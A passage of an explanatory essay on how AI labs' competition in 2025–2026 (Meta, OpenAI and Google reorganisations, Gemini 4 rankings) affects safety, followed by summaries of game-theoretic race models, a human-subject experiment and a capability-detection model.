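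In October Meta cut about 600 jobs from the division but spared the small team of recruits who were building its next model. FAIR, the company's older research laboratory, lost staff, including Yuandong Tian, who had written most of Facebook's Go program. Yann LeCun announced his departure the following month.

By August 2026 Meta had a model that ranked above anything Google had released. Wang had been there for 14 months, long enough to assemble a team and train a new model, so the reorganisation may well have caused the improvement. But Meta might have achieved the same result without shrinking FAIR.

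### OpenAI's code red

Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025. Its benchmark scores and fast-growing user numbers led OpenAI to declare a code red, three years after ChatGPT had led Google to do the same. In a memo on 1 December, Sam Altman told staff to concentrate on making ChatGPT faster, more reliable and more personal, according to The Information and The Wall Street Journal. He encouraged temporary transfers between teams and set up a daily call for the people responsible for these improvements.

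OpenAI briefly postponed work on advertising, shopping and health agents, and a personalised daily briefing called Pulse. It launched a health service in January 2026 and began testing advertisements in February. The order was easy to reverse because it had postponed products rather than long-term research and had left the company's leaders and structure in place.

OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.2, ten days after the memo. The Verge reported that the company had planned to release it later in December. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's products, said the model had been in development for many months and that the code red was not the reason for releasing it that week. She was right about the development time, since nobody can build a leading model in ten days. Altman had also written in the memo that a new reasoning model, due the following week, beat Gemini 3 in OpenAI's own tests. The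 code red could have affected the release date and final adjustments to the model, but little else.

### Google's late flagship

Google's lead did not last either. By April 2026 Anthropic was previewing Claude Mythos, and Sergey Brin told hundreds of employees at a meeting that DeepMind had to move faster, according to Reuters. He also used his influence as a co-founder to push resources towards particular areas, including recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human intervention.

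In May Google presented Gemini 3.5 Pro at its developer conference and promised to release it in June. It missed that date and another in mid-July. *Google’s next Gemini upgrade might not arrive as soon as expected* (Pal, 2026) reports that the model had failed to meet internal goals for coding. A Google spokesperson said in August that the model was still in testing, but Google later abandoned it, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *追求“跑分”但“实测”平平，谷歌“新旗舰”Gemini 4被内部员工质疑* (鲍). A Bloomberg analyst estimated that one training run for a leading model can cost up to $400 million.

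Reuters' sources blamed long-standing problems inside Google. Compute was short and the Gemini project's leads disagreed, so coding did not get enough resources, according to a summary of the story in 财联社's *谷歌AI急了！从创始人下场督战到DeepMind大洗牌，Gemini能否实现突围？* (2026). Slow internal procedures made this worse. Google's cloud division and DeepMind were also competing for a limited supply of the company's AI chips.

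A DeepMind engineer was more specific, telling Nolan that in the summer of 2025 Google was preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat while its rivals were moving ahead in coding and agents. If so, Google fell behind partly because it was still responding to ChatGPT. Coding tools turned out to matter well beyond programming because companies built general office assistants on the same technology. Google acknowledged that it needed to improve in coding and agents but did not endorse the engineer's explanation.

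The effort to catch up was hard on staff. The same engineer described a long period of 60-hour weeks and said that constant "crunch time" burns people out. In one week in June, Google lost Noam Shazeer, a co-lead of Gemini, to OpenAI and John Jumper, who had led the protein work, to Anthropic. Employees attributed such departures to frustration at being behind, rivals' pay and the chance to own shares in a company before it went public. Others resigned over Google's April deal to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks.

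### The changes of 5 August

On 5 August 2026 Demis Hassabis stopped running DeepMind day to day and became its chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over as a senior vice president reporting to Sundar Pichai. Google told Reuters that Kavukcuoglu would have the final say on DeepMind's major decisions, according to 智东西's *谷歌大调整内幕* (2026).

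Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals, Gemini's original technical co-leads, left the same day. They and two other prominent Google engineers founded Discovery Loop, which aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Alphabet is a founding investor and will supply computing. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reports that a spokesperson said the departures and Hassabis's move were not connected. Alphabet's investment suggests that the founders left on good terms, but it doesn't show whether Gemini's troubles influenced them.

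Pichai and Hassabis explained the change in notes to staff, which Google published in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. They said Kavukcuoglu would speed up work on models and products, while Hassabis would have time for science and the larger questions about AGI. Pichai wrote that he and Hassabis had long been discussing such a role. He also wrote that Google was "super focused on the areas where we need to improve", but he did not mention the late model.

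Three DeepMind engineers saw the change as a transfer of power from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, where Kavukcuoglu works. Google denied this and said DeepMind would keep its research autonomy. Some evidence supports the engineers' view. DeepMind no longer has its own chief executive, and on 6 August its leaders told staff that several nontechnical teams would move into Google's corporate structure.

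The change in authority over Gemini was smaller than it looked. Hassabis had handed most of Gemini's management to his deputies soon after the project began in 2023, and Kavukcuoglu had overseen the models for more than a year. Peers concluded in *What Google’s AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession* that the news didn't mean much, because Kavukcuoglu was already running DeepMind day to day. Hassabis wrote that Gemini had been in good hands "for a while". The reshuffle probably mattered more for research outside Gemini, where Hassabis had still been the senior defender of long-term work.

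### Research outside Gemini

Under Hassabis, DeepMind pursued a wider range of research than its rivals, and staff had considerable freedom to work on projects not directly related to Gemini. Google did not immediately say what would happen to the teams whose leaders had left. Some employees feared that DeepMind would become less able to protect research from commercial demands. Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu assured them that daily work would stay the same.

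Staff expressed these fears within days of the announcement, so they were predicting cuts. DeepMind has since published substantial mathematics, which suggests that it still does research without an obvious product. But the agents behind the class-group proof ran on an internal version of Gemini 4, so that work also tested and advertised the main model. The proof is weak evidence about the prospects of projects that don't use Gemini.

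DeepMind had already become less open under Hassabis. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the laboratory was holding back generative AI papers it considered strategic for six months, and that researchers needed approval from more people to publish. Google had good reason to worry about helping competitors, because its researchers had published the transformer, the neural network design behind ChatGPT, in 2017. But a delay also keeps outsiders from checking and building on the work, and it can hurt researchers whose reputations depend on publishing. Google still publishes hundreds of papers a year.

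The three companies' responses differed in how much they changed and how easily they could undo it:

| | Meta, 2025 | OpenAI, December 2025 | Google, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | New division under an outsider, Alexandr Wang | No change of leaders | Kavukcuoglu has the final say at DeepMind |
| Staffing | Expensive recruits, then about 600 job cuts | Temporary transfers to ChatGPT | Senior departures; bonuses to keep others; some teams moved into Google |
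| Compute | Huge spending on new data centres | No announced change | Brin pushed for more in chosen areas; cloud managers hoped for less conflict over chips |
| Work stopped or postponed | Behemoth postponed; FAIR reduced | Advertising, shopping and health agents, Pulse | Gemini 3.5 Pro abandoned; plans for some other research unclear |

### Gemini 4

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026. It gave the model first to a small group of trusted cybersecurity partners and planned to offer it to paying subscribers after more tests, according to 凤凰网科技's *谷歌发布旗舰AI模型Gemini 4 Argon 内部质疑编程实战表现* (2026). Argon led on several benchmarks, including a cybersecurity test where it beat OpenAI's Astra.

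Bloomberg reported the same day that some Google employees found the model less impressive in their own work. They said it struggled with some coding tasks, and one source singled out user interface design for websites and apps. Two people familiar with the model suspected "benchmaxxing", or building a model to score well on tests at the expense of its usefulness. Other employees thought Google had caught up. Google called the claims about coding inaccurate but answered mainly by pointing to a general statement of confidence Kavukcuoglu had made a week earlier (Schoon, 2026, *Google stands by Gemini 4 performance as some claim it 'struggles'*).

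The next two releases did better on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index:

| Date | Google's model | Position |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 | Briefly first |
| August 2026 | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Behind Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese laboratories |
| 28 October 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | First, nine points above Argon |
| 18 November 2026 | Gemini 4 Neon | Third, behind Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra |

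Micah Hill-Smith, a co-founder of Artificial Analysis, ranked Google sixth or seventh among companies in August. Carbon was open only to selected users when it took first place, and it lost the lead within three weeks.

Neon's coding result is more informative than its overall rank because coding was the weakness that had delayed Gemini 3.5 Pro. Artificial Analysis found that Neon performed about as well as Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 as a coding agent, at about half the cost per task. This is good evidence that Google had largely fixed the problem by mid-November, at least on the kinds of tasks tested.

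A high rank can also hide a practical fault, such as slowness. Kernel's *Why is Gemini 4 Carbon taking so long?* (2026) describes a private test of agents fixing bugs in existing software. Carbon spent close to an hour on tasks that Opus and Astra routinely finished in minutes. Other developers also complained that it was slow. Someone waiting for an answer might reasonably prefer a faster model ranked several places lower.

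### Whether the reorganisation caused the recovery

Google released Argon eight weeks after the August changes. It had said before the changes that it was already training Gemini 4, and Hassabis praised progress on the model in his note of 5 August. The new management therefore can't have been responsible for the model's basic design or for starting its training.

Carbon came 12 weeks after the changes, and Neon came 15 weeks after them. That is enough time to improve a trained model considerably, for instance with more reinforcement learning on coding tasks. Kavukcuoglu could also have settled disputes about chips or approved releases faster. But Carbon's nine-point gain over Argon may equally have come from a plan Google made before August.

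Kavukcuoglu's promotion is a particularly weak explanation. It gave him more power over the rest of DeepMind, but he was already overseeing Gemini when Google took the lead in November 2025 and was still overseeing it when Google fell behind.

Earlier decisions had more time to take effect. Brin made his appeal in April, five months before Argon. Abandoning Gemini 3.5 Pro presumably freed people and chips for its successor, though it is unclear exactly when Google did so. The lead also tends to change hands when a company releases a new flagship. Google's last Pro model before Gemini 4 came out in February 2026, so Google was bound to slip as rivals released newer models and likely to climb once it released its own.

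The recovery therefore probably came mostly from the completion of Gemini 4, and only a little from the reorganisation. A better test of the reorganisation will be the first model Google plans and trains entirely under the new management. Even then, the effect of the new structure will be hard to separate from that of more compute.

### Revenue as the measure

OpenAI changed its priorities again a year after its code red, this time for financial reasons. On 3 December 2026, Greg Brockman told staff that "time-discounted revenue" was now the company's "north star", according to *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report. He asked them to consider a project's effect on revenue before starting it. Weekly users, which OpenAI had valued most until then, became a "proxy metric". In early 2018, Brockman had wanted to judge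 OpenAI by its major demonstrations.

Discounting makes later revenue count for less. A standard formula is

value today = expected revenue / (1 + r)^t

where t is the number of years until the money arrives and r is the yearly discount rate. Brockman's rate is not public. If it were 50%, $100 million would be worth about $82 million today if it arrived in six months, but only $44 million if it arrived in two years. The slower project would have to earn almost twice as much to compete. Research whose revenue nobody can estimate would do even worse.

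Brockman also told staff that most projects should aim for about six months, because "two years is an eternity in AI". Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI Has a New North Star, and It’s Not More Users*, quotes him as saying that greater efficiency would let OpenAI use more compute for "revenue-generating purposes". She contrasts the memo with Altman's statement in September that OpenAI was delaying its stock market listing because it needed to be able to make decisions that were not obviously in its shareholders' interest.

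OpenAI was under immediate pressure from investors as well as rivals. It planned to go public in 2027, but its revenue had stalled at about $50 billion a year, nearly 20% below target. Anthropic had overtaken it in revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Topping a benchmark may help close that gap, but the new rule would require a model's supporters to explain how.

Brockman made exceptions for long-term bets such as drug development and for work that keeps OpenAI at the frontier of reasoning models. The second exception probably covers mathematics. OpenAI published its disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture the day after the memo, though the work must have begun earlier. Researchers whose projects won't lead to a product within six months or to a better reasoning model will have a harder time getting compute.

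## What race models and experiments show about safety

Nobody can observe whether OpenAI would have tested ChatGPT for longer in 2022 if Anthropic had not existed. In a formal model or an experiment, researchers can change one condition of a race and keep the rest fixed. These methods rely on simplified assumptions, so they are better at explaining how rivalry could affect safety than at measuring how much it has done so.

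### Knowing a rival's position

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, a report from Oxford University that a journal published in 2016, imagined several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. It then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

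c − s

The team with the highest score wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever precautions the losers took.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who succeeds, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

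Suppose there are two teams, with μ = 2 and e = 1. Team A has a capability of 1.5 and team B 1.3. Team A wins in every case, but the danger depends on what the teams know.

| What the teams know | A's safety level | Chance of disaster | Average chance over all possible capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 0.75 | 25% | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 0.2 | 80% | 42% |

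When neither team knows either team's capability, a small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by half the size of the cut. It also raises the risk of disaster by the full size of the cut in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss cancel out, so both teams stay safe. A team that knows only its own capability takes more risk the weaker it is.

When both capabilities are public, A knows that B would drop every precaution if doing so could win the race. B would then score 1.3, which A can match only with a safety level of 0.2 or lower. But if B's capability were 0.3, A could keep complete safety and still win, so publishing the capabilities would cut the danger from 25% to zero.

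A public demonstration could therefore give the leader more reason to cut safety if it reveals that a rival is close, or less if it reveals that the rival is far behind. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that more information raises the risk, but their formulas include exceptions. With μ at 1 and e at 0.5, the average risk is 56% when each team knows only its own capability and 42% when both capabilities are public. Sharing information is less dangerous between teams that can tolerate each other's success.

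Adding teams usually increases the risk. With five teams instead of two in the first example, the average risk is at least 60%, whatever the teams know.

### When companies can cooperate

The teams in that model choose once and can't make agreements. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, three OpenAI researchers, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), consider when companies could do better. They argue that competition leads to a race to the bottom when being first is valuable, caution takes time, and companies don't bear the full consequences of the harm they cause. They acknowledge that being first may not be worth much, since later companies can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes.

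Like AI companies, drug companies want to be first, but regulation, lawsuits and customers' demands keep their safety standards up. AI customers find it much harder to judge whether a product is safe, and some of the harm falls on people who never bought it. A race to the bottom on safety can leave both companies and customers worse off, unlike a price war, in which companies lose money but customers gain.

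Askell and colleagues describe a company's choice with four payoffs. The company gets a if it and its rival are both careful, b if only it is careful, c if only the rival is, and d if neither is. If p is the chance it gives the rival of being careful, it should be careful when

p·a + (1 − p)·b > p·c + (1 − p)·d

Suppose two companies get 3 points each if both are careful and 1 point each if both cut corners. If only one cuts corners, it gets 4 points and the other gets 0. Each company then gains 1 point by cutting corners, whatever its rival does, even though both would prefer 3 points each to 1. If a fine lowers the payoff for being the only one to cut corners from 4 to 2, a company expects to do better by being careful whenever it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to be careful too.

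Each term in the formula gives a condition that helps cooperation:

- **Trust:** companies expect each other to be careful (high p).
- **Shared gains:** being careful together pays well (high a).
- **Low exposure:** a company loses little if it alone is careful (high b).
- **Low advantage:** a company gains little by exploiting a careful rival (low c).
- **Shared losses:** everyone suffers if nobody is careful (low d).

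Close competition weakens these conditions, because a small cut in safety can then change who wins. OpenAI's Charter promise to stop competing with a careful rival was meant for such a case. Cooperation is easier when companies expect to keep competing, since they can reward restraint and retaliate against cheating. They lose that opportunity if one decisive invention ends the race.

Trust depends on evidence about how a rival behaves, but a demonstration usually shows only what the rival's system can do, not how carefully the rival tested it. Askell and colleagues recommend joint safety research, more outside oversight, rewards for meeting high standards, and correcting mistaken beliefs about rivals' interests. They also compare two American self-regulation schemes. The nuclear industry's scheme has a better reputation than the chemical industry's, perhaps because a government regulator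 can punish plants that ignore it.

### Pacing and hidden progress

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time, from a complete pause (0) to full speed (1). A safety threshold, the level of capability that current safety research and institutions can handle, rises at a constant rate g. Once the more capable firm passes the threshold, a disaster can end both firms' profits, and the risk grows as that firm moves further past it. Firms that advance together along the threshold are "pacing".

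A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. The outcome depends on λ, a measure of how dangerous it is for both firms to race from the threshold:

| Danger of racing | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|
| λ below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
| λ between the two limits | Racing or pacing |
| λ above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not racing at all times |

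With α at 2, β at 1 and g at 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. If faster safety research raises g to 0.9, the limits fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and firms will pace at much lower levels of danger. Between the limits, both firms would be better off pacing, but neither can bring this about by slowing down alone, so the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do.

Greater danger can make firms more restrained, because a disaster would cost them their own profits. This only works if the firms recognise the danger and can punish a rival that cheats, for example by keeping to a slower pace until the rival speeds up, then racing permanently.

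A rival takes longer to punish secret racing when progress is hidden. Suppose the rival sees a firm's new system only on release, after a delay L. A firm that secretly races gains a lead of (1 − g)L before the rival can react. If g is 0.5 and the delay is six months, the lead equals three months of full-speed work, and the firm keeps it even if the rival then races too.

Fudenberg and Koh's formulas can show how much the delay in detection matters. This example uses the same α and β, with g at 0.5, a discount rate of 3 and a constant danger of 0.9 above the threshold. Relative to its starting profit, a firm gets 0.40 from pacing, 0.34 from racing if its rival notices at once, and 0.42 from racing if its rival never notices. It therefore prefers to pace when detection is quick, and pacing can survive a delay of up to about 0.6 of the model's units of time. Racing remains a possible outcome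 at any delay, so openness makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it.

This seems to contradict *Racing to the Precipice*, where knowledge of a rival generally raises the risk. The two models differ in what a firm can do with that knowledge. Armstrong's teams choose once, so a leader that knows a rival is close can only use this to work out how much safety it must give up to win. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to each other for years, which lets them deter cheating. Laboratories now seem to compete more like Fudenberg and Koh's firms, though a laboratory deciding on a single release two weeks before a rival's is more like one of Armstrong's teams.

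Openness can do harm even when firms interact repeatedly. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a firm may suspect that its rival will never stop. Greater openness speeds up detection, so a firm loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped before stopping too. If both firms wait, neither stops. At intermediate levels of trust, more openness can therefore first eliminate an outcome in which both stop early, then restore it once detection is fast enough.

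Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators such as METR could follow progress from inside a company, so that rivals would learn of an acceleration before the release. A demonstration is a poor substitute for this monitoring because the laboratory chooses when to give it and what to include. DeepMind kept AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui quiet for more than three months, the kind of deployment delay that makes pacing harder.

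### An experiment with paired players

All these models assume that players calculate their best move. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied what people actually do. They recruited 471 people through the online platform Prolific and analysed 2,888 choices by 338 of them. The most common reason for exclusion was running out of time at some stage.

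Each participant represented a company racing against one other company. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. They then saw each other's choices and progress. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, for an expected length of nine rounds.

The player who had gone further received 100 points, and tied players got 50 each. In each round, each player also earned 1 point if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. Participants received a fixed £2 for taking part, plus £2 per 100 points.

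Unsafe choices created a risk of a setback that would wipe out all the player's points from the race, but only if the player won or tied. The chance of a setback was the maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe. This maximum was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For players who make the same choice in every round, the rules give these expected points in a nine-round race:

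| Player's choice | Rival's choice | 10% maximum | 60% maximum | 90% maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

In the 10% group, two Unsafe players could expect to score slightly more than two Safe ones, so neither had much reason to be careful. In the 90% group, choosing Unsafe every round was a very poor strategy, but a single Unsafe choice was enough to beat a rival who always chose Safe. In a nine-round race, that single choice carried only a 10% risk of a setback, and its expected payoff was about 99 points, compared with 59 for a tie.

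Players chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% in both the 60% and 90% groups. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered a prediction that people would be safer at 90% than at 60%, but they found almost no difference (0.03 standard deviations, p = 0.84). They added the 10% group after these results surprised them. It differed from the other groups by 0.34 and 0.32 standard deviations, and both differences were barely significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.049). Players' willingness to take risks, measured by a separate choice between gambles, did not predict how they raced.

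The clearest pattern, which came from an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance, was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if a rival had just done so. Their odds of choosing it were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the statistical model. In the type of model the researchers had planned, which allows for differences between pairs, the odds were only 1.3 times as high and the result narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). People probably respond to a rival's risk-taking, but the size of the response is uncertain.

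The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step behind raised a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This effect was just significant (p = 0.048) in an analysis that controlled for the player's first choice, but not in one that didn't (p = 0.11). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimate was reversed, with those who were ahead more likely to choose it again. This may be because players who prefer Unsafe tend to get ahead by choosing it, which makes the effect of position hard to isolate.

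Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that policy should reduce competitive pressure. That is plausible, but every player in the experiment had a rival, so the results can't show how people would have behaved without one. The setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas in a real AI disaster one laboratory's carelessness could harm a careful laboratory too.

Players always saw the race position, so this experiment didn't compare open and hidden progress either. But players seem to have reacted more reliably to a rival's risk-taking than to its lead. If laboratories behave similarly, news that a rival has skipped its safety tests may lead others to cut more corners on safety than news of an impressive result would.

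### How much of the hurry comes from the prize

A laboratory may develop AI too fast because it wants the prize for being first, or because it ignores the danger it creates for its rivals. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates these causes in a model of three laboratories moving from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory decides how much of its compute to use to make its AI more capable, and a catastrophe at any of them ruins all three.

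A laboratory accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the total danger by at least

N·r + κ(N − 1)π

With three laboratories (N), a monthly discount rate (r) of 0.25%, a value of 0.075 for a head start in the contest (κ) and a prize that makes up half of everything at stake (π = 0.5), the required reduction is about 8.3%. Of this, 0.25 percentage points come from ordinary impatience, 0.5 from ignoring the danger to rivals and 7.5 from the contest. If the laboratories all followed a rule that maximised their joint value, they would accept the delay for a reduction of just 0.25%.

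| Situation | Length of the transition | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 18 months | 75% |
| No prize for speed | 55 months | 12% |
| One common rule for all three | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule. But if each laboratory must first account for all the danger its own research creates, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest then closes only 39% of the original gap. The contest and the neglect of danger to rivals multiply each other's effects, so neither order is the right one, and the average across the two orders is 65%. If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead, removing the contest closes 69% of the gap when it comes first and 20% when it comes second. The average is then 44%, which makes ignoring the danger to rivals the larger cause.

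These percentages are illustrations, not estimates for real companies. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also chose κ so that racing laboratories would spend half their compute on capability research, and acknowledges that the contest had to be powerful to produce that result. The more useful finding is that neither cause alone produced such fast development.

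If one laboratory slows to the coordinated pace, the other two cut their research from 50% of compute to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls by 18 percentage points, to 57%. This reduction is about a quarter of what a rule binding all three would achieve, but it still contradicts the claim that restraint by one company is pointless.

Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to internal controls and outside audits but not to a limit on speed, and the accord sets no penalties. In the model, the accord does not change the incentive to race. If the audits led every laboratory to devote 25% of its compute to safety instead of 5%, the modelled chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%, even though the laboratories would race faster in response.

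Demonstrations could affect this race through κ, because a month's head start becomes more valuable if customers and investors follow whoever had the last impressive result. Doubling κ raises the chance of catastrophe to 81%, and halving it lowers the chance to 49%. Publishing the research would have the opposite effect. If every laboratory immediately shared what it learned about making AI more capable, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the coordinated pace. A demonstration shows that a laboratory is ahead but keeps its method private, so laboratories can still compete for a lead.

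### Slower detection of dangers

Firms can restrain themselves because of a danger only if they know about it. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model the tests that are supposed to tell them. Their model puts danger on a single scale and gives tests a detection rate k at each level. Once a system is d points past a danger threshold, the chance that the tests have still missed it is

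e^(−kd)

If the threshold is 5, the system has reached 10 and k is 0.5 throughout, the chance of having missed the crossing is about 8%. If nobody has paid for harder tests and k drops to 0.1 above level 6, the chance rises to 41%.

Bova and colleagues then simulate a market in which investment in new tests starts high and falls as competition grows. The early tests work well for a while, so the laboratory's estimates of danger look accurate. Later systems become too advanced for the tests, and the estimates increasingly understate the danger. In one respect this is worse than having poor tests from the start, because the early success encourages people to trust the later results.

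The fall in investment is an assumption of the simulation, so the result shows how detection would change if competition cut spending on tests, but not whether competition does so. The model also leaves out false alarms, and its numbers are only examples.

A rival's demonstration can shorten testing by creating what Bova and colleagues call a "soft deadline". A laboratory that can guess when its rival will release a product has a reason to finish its own tests before then, which is consistent with the short testing periods that OpenAI's testers reported. The demonstration can also help testers by showing that an ability is possible. When one company's model is good at finding software flaws, other companies know to test their own models for that ability. But demonstrations can leave out dangerous abilities, because companies choose them to impress people rather than to reveal dangers.

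### How laboratories differ from the players

In most of these models, there is only one prize. Real laboratories compete for several at once, including customers, researchers and first place on various benchmarks, and the lead has changed hands repeatedly. A laboratory beaten to one milestone therefore loses less than the loser of a modeled race, which should make it less tempted to gamble everything on winning, although frequent milestones also create frequent deadlines.

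Two-player models make retaliation look too easy. If one of two firms breaks an agreement, the other knows whom to punish. With six or more serious competitors, a laboratory that speeds up to punish one violator also threatens the companies that kept their word. All of them would have to join the agreement, including those in countries with different laws.

The assumption that each firm has one decision-maker is probably the least realistic. An executive ordered the release of ChatGPT while outside directors apparently knew nothing about it, and the safety staff who tested GPT-4o did not set its launch date. A company can race even when many people in it would prefer to slow down. Suppliers and investors also have their own aims. OpenAI's Dota 2 matches were partly for Musk and potential recruits, so a rival who saw them as a threat would have misread part of their purpose.

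Players in the models also learn a rival's true position, sometimes after a delay, whereas laboratories rely on what the rival chooses to show them or on rumour. The edited Gemini video made Google's model look more capable than it was, and a false rumour about Anthropic's plans probably hurried ChatGPT's release. In the two-team example, suppose team B has a capability of only 0.3 but convinces team A that it has 1.3. Team A then needlessly cuts its safety level from 1 to 0.2, which raises the chance of disaster from zero to 80%.

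Finally, the models assume that moving faster makes a disaster more likely. That is reasonable when a laboratory hurries to train and release a powerful general system. The danger from a Go match or a published proof comes mainly from the response it provokes, such as a rival rushing out a product.
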